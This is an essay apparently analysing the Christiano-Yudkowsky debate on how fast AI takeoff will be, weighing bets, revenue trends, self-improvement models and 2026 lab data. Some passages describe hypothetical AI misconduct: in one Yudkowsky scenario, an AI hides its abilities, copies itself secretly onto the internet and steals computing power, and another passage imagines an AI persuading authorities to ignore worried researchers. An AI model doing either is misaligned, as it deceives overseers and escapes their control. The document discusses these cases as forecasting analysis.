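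The most plausible bottleneck is computing power. Early versions of the new method might need a thousand times as much as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap could take years. Even a simple method could take a long time to develop. A short guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but it took years to get from that core to today's systems. Developers could also combine a half-finished version of the new method with language models, which would make it useful sooner. Byrnes doubts this would help, because he thinks the parts of the new method will do little that language models can't until nearly all the parts are in place.

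Nobody can test this before someone finds the method. But scarce computing power is the only kind that slows a new approach down, and the data centers companies build for language models are also available for whatever replaces them. Heavy investment therefore makes a leap less likely within the approach companies are funding, but it could make a leap from a different approach larger. Christiano's argument about competition is strong if the current approach leads to AGI, and much weaker if it doesn't.

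### Coding assistants and Nvidia

Codex, OpenAI's first coding model, was new when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in September 2021. Christiano predicted that its value would be modest compared with the research behind it. He suggested that annual revenue might quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

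Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025, but actual revenue was far higher. In July 2024, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that GitHub Copilot, an assistant that originally ran on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that its coding agent Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its public release.

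Programmers were already paying for weaker coding assistants before Claude Code, so its revenue looks like a jump only when considered alone. Revenue for the whole field rose steeply but without a sudden break. Going from $10 million in late 2021 to $1 billion in late 2025 requires slightly more than tripling every year, and the field's actual growth must have been faster, because the $1 billion covers only Claude Code. In Christiano's example of a takeoff that narrowly counts as slow, AI output triples every year. If it quadrupled every year, the takeoff would no longer count as slow. Revenue from one kind of product may not be a good guide to AI output as a whole, but the growth of coding assistants shows how progress could be as smooth as Christiano expected and still too fast to meet his definition of a slow takeoff.

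Christiano's forecast for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was less accurate. He thought that Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost and couldn't keep doing so, because companies like Google would catch up. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and offered TSMC, which manufactures the chips, as a comparison. According to Nvidia's annual reports, its gross margin rose from about 65 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to 75 percent three years later, which means it went from charging about 2.9 times its production costs to charging 4 times. By September 2025 its shares had risen roughly eightfold since the conversation, while TSMC's had about doubled.

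Christiano explained Nvidia's lead by saying it hadn't sold many chips, so rivals had little to gain by competing. But the lead lasted for years after the market became enormous, which is evidence against the idea that heavy investment quickly erodes an advantage. It's weaker evidence for a sudden leap in AI, since Nvidia sells its chips to many competing developers.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction to disagree about, because Yudkowsky also expects fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance of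 gold. At 16 percent, he would get one bit of credit if an AI won gold (log₂ of 16/8), and Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit if none did (log₂ of 92/84).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

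Christiano had written beforehand that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. That is a large update for one contest, since it implies that a gold medal is 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be hard as it is otherwise. But he also said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem proving had been low. His case depends on crowded fields, so the second comment seems more accurate.

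The problems were also uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both systems solved the same five of the six problems, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The other problem was much harder than anything AI had solved at the time. Christiano was too pessimistic about the medal, but the way he lost fits his view of competition quite well, because two rival laboratories using somewhat different methods announced the same score within days of each other.

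### Smooth scores and sudden successes

Even if laboratories stay close together, a smooth trend in test scores can hide sudden changes in what AI can do. In the comments that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses, Matthew Barnett noted that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from a perplexity score which abilities would come with it. Christiano said he was happy to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark instead.

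Steady improvement can also bring sudden success on an all-or-nothing task such as breaking into a computer network. If an attack takes 50 independent steps and all of them have to work, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of success from about 0.5 percent to 60 percent. An attacker gets little from a model that almost breaks in, so on tasks like this a slightly worse AI has a much smaller effect. Christiano's argument therefore has to rest on work where partial success is already worth paying for.

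## Self-improvement and the world just before AGI

Partial success is useful in AI research. A model that writes half the code for an experiment saves a researcher time, even if it could not have come up with the experiment. This bears on the best-known argument for a sudden takeoff, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

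Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that AI will at some point make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. He meant the gain in overall output after all the real bottlenecks, so an AI that only helps to lay out a chip doesn't count. Research might then take six months to double in speed again, and three months to double after that. He thought an AI working alone would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason for that to wait until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He compared this to culture, which overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, without first having to become infinitely fast.

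If successive doublings of research speed take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, the infinite series of doublings ends within 24 months. Research is eight times as fast after 21 months, and 64 times as fast less than three months later. The growth is continuous, but most of it happens in the last few months.

The durations halve only if each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. If each takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings last 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and the whole series takes 48 months. If each takes twice as much, every doubling lasts 12 months and there is no explosion. So the length of a continuous takeoff depends heavily on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance of a takeoff of less than a year and a 60 percent chance of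 one of less than five years, even without a discontinuity. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

### The reactor objection

Yudkowsky complains that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. His example is a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 37% of the starting number of neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 2.7 times the starting number. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has almost died out and the second has grown almost 22,000-fold.

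The growth rate in this example passes smoothly through zero, from minus 0.1 percent per generation to plus 0.1 percent, and the outcomes diverge because so many generations follow. The effect depends on how long a generation lasts compared with how fast the factor rises. In a reactor, a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI means one model helping to build the next, and that takes six months, then 1,000 generations take 500 years and nobody would notice a factor of 1.001. At a factor of 1.5, AI would double in ability about every ten months.

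Yudkowsky imagines much shorter generations. In one of his scenarios, a laboratory's AI tentatively helps to build smaller AIs, and the next version works on itself. The excited staff give it ten times the computing power. It then realizes that it should hide its abilities, builds a secret copy elsewhere on the internet and steals more computing power. He offers this as one possibility among many, but a generation might last hours in any scenario like it.

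He also points out that people took only 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. By analogy, he expects mediocre self-improvement perhaps a month before great self-improvement. But culture drove the human improvement, and 10,000 years is about 400 human generations. Christiano's timescale seems better early on, when new AI still depends on human researchers and long training runs. It becomes less reliable as AI takes over the work.

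The comparison also leaves out human researchers. A pile below the critical point can keep running if an outside source supplies neutrons. With a multiplication factor of k, it eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source alone would supply, which is twice as much at k = 0.5 and ten times as much at k = 0.9. Human researchers are like that outside source. AI that can't yet sustain its own improvement would still multiply their progress, so research should speed up noticeably before AI can improve itself without them. How much warning that gives depends on how fast k rises.

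### When the last human leaves

A related worry is that output will jump when AI takes over the last step of a process. Suppose AI does a fraction *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, which is 2 times at 50 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. The speedup grows without limit as *a* approaches 100 percent.

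The economists Jones and Tonetti similarly describe growth as constrained by the tasks still performed by labor, which improves slowly. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* accepts that automating almost everything could have far less impact than automating everything.

Christiano replies that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be contributing only modestly to it. The reasoning seems to be that a company can drop its human workers whenever it likes and accept a slightly worse product. It will do so once the process runs as well without them, so the switch changes nothing at that moment, although progress may be steeper afterwards.

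Yudkowsky thought this barely mattered to his view, and added that it poorly described how machines replaced horses in transport or people in Go. The reply holds only if AI can do the last task at least badly and nobody is forcing the company to keep people in the process. If a regulator requires a human signature on every experiment and then drops the rule, output can jump.

### Research at Anthropic in 2026

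In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how much better the results get with fixed resources.

Five years later, METR tried to measure it from inside a laboratory. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

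The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Work with clear answers may also speed up more than the rest of research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

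Anthropic's own figures also support this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the level is hard to trust, but the rise is too large to dismiss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

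Producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa has modeled why. In his strictest case, where half the work is not coding and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even free and instant coding can only double output. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

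AI that is mediocre at improving AI has existed for at least several months. That fits Christiano's account better than one in which this stage lasts an hour. But his milestone was a doubling for the whole field, and METR found a doubling at one company on one kind of task.

If we count October 2026 as his first doubling anyway, and the next ones take six months, three months and so on, the series ends a year later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar date with what she calls the naive extrapolation, that superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's own figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the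 end of that year. These extrapolations assume that improvements don't get much harder to find, which a few months of data can't show.

### More change, sooner

In the fast-moving world that Christiano expects just before AGI, getting a 12-month lead over everyone else would be as hard as developing airplanes 30 years early. The comparison is about right if world output is doubling every year by then, since it now takes 25 years to double.

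But a lead of less than 12 months can still be decisive. In the same world, a two-month lead equals about four years of progress at present rates, and a laboratory could gain that lead just by keeping a finished model to itself.

If Christiano is right, safety researchers should plan for many competing systems and overstretched governments. They can study smaller failures first and use weaker AI for part of their work. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might instead plan for a single project that builds AGI almost unnoticed and has to make it safe on the first try.

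It isn't clear that a slow takeoff is safer. One of the essay's first readers pointed out that after a fast takeoff, a safe AI only has to be strong enough to stop people from building a dangerous one. After a slow takeoff, it has to compete with dangerous AIs that are already running, and its safety features probably make it somewhat less capable. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier. He warned against collecting plans that each work in one simple scenario, since the real situation will be messier than any of those scenarios.

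Yudkowsky doubts that visible upheaval would make people act sensibly. He noted that during the Covid pandemic, regulators kept to their usual slow pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly got their own doses.

Christiano's slogan that slower takeoff means faster progress is also a poor guide to planning because, as Yudkowsky objected, the two kinds of takeoff needn't reach superintelligence on the same date. Suppose a fast takeoff would happen in 2030, while a slow one would start transforming the economy in 2029 and produce superintelligence in 2035. The slow takeoff brings large effects one year earlier, which is the only difference the slogan covers, but it also gives people five more years to prepare for superintelligence.

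### Deployment lag and models held back

Another argument for a jump is that companies take years to put new technology to use, but AGI will spread much faster than earlier AI did. Christiano expects the delay to shrink gradually as AI becomes more powerful, with intermediate systems taking an intermediate length of time to deploy.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the delay comes from law and bureaucracy, which a slightly better AI wouldn't speed up. An AI that could build houses cheaply would still need planning permission. For this reason, he expects weak AI to have little effect on output until an AI appears that doesn't need anyone's approval. Christiano answered that there is plenty to improve in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centers, and that it would be strange if every country refused to allow it.

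Christiano did think a hard takeoff very likely in one case, where people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day start using it. The unused ability would build up in the meantime.

Two AI laboratories paused some development or release of frontier models in late 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

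None of this comes close to the situation Christiano described. A 14-day wait is much shorter than the time between models, so it delays each improvement without letting several pile up. But if a ban on using AI for AI research lasted several years while chips and models kept improving, lifting it would release all the accumulated progress at once.

However, withholding releases can create a jump for everyone outside the laboratory. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that capabilities stepped up once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. With internal models included, progress has clearly been accelerating. So a government that sees only the products can perceive an abrupt change where the company's staff see continuous progress.

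### Output as a measure

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using world output to measure takeoff at all. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth accelerates. Political or military skills might be easier to develop than the skills needed to run an economy. A very clever AI that cost a million dollars a day could advise a faction long before AI was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. An AI with bad aims might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers.

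Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with about 0.09 percent a year for the world's population over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

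His general point still holds. He would rather judge a takeoff by whether small failures give warning before large ones, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become. These are hard to measure, but they are what safety plans depend on. Economic output can also mislead in the other direction. If the first AGI is very expensive to run, the economy might pass Christiano's doubling test years after people had lost control.

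### The economy in late 2026

AI's abilities and sales have grown very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

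Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

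AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". World output is growing at about 3 percent a year, roughly a sixth of the 19 percent needed to double in 4 years. The world has not yet had a year of 10 percent growth, which Christiano in 2021 thought very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

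Yudkowsky's expectation that weak AI would barely show up in GDP has held up so far, but his doubts about investment have not. He said in 2021 that trillions of dollars going into AI sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and Furman now says the data center buildout is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history.

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is about 0.1 percent of world output. If it kept growing eightfold a year, it would reach about half of present world output in three years. Revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI produces, and growth that fast rarely lasts. But eightfold annual growth in AI output would be far faster than the threefold growth that only just passes the doubling test.

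Christiano's prediction could still hold if adoption is slow, because his test compares two rates of growth in output and does not depend on when AGI arrives. Regulators, construction times and cautious customers hold back a 1-year doubling more than a 4-year one, so the 4-year doubling might still come first, as he predicted. AGI could then exist before the 4-year doubling had finished, and the takeoff would count as slow even though the world had not been transformed before AGI arrived.
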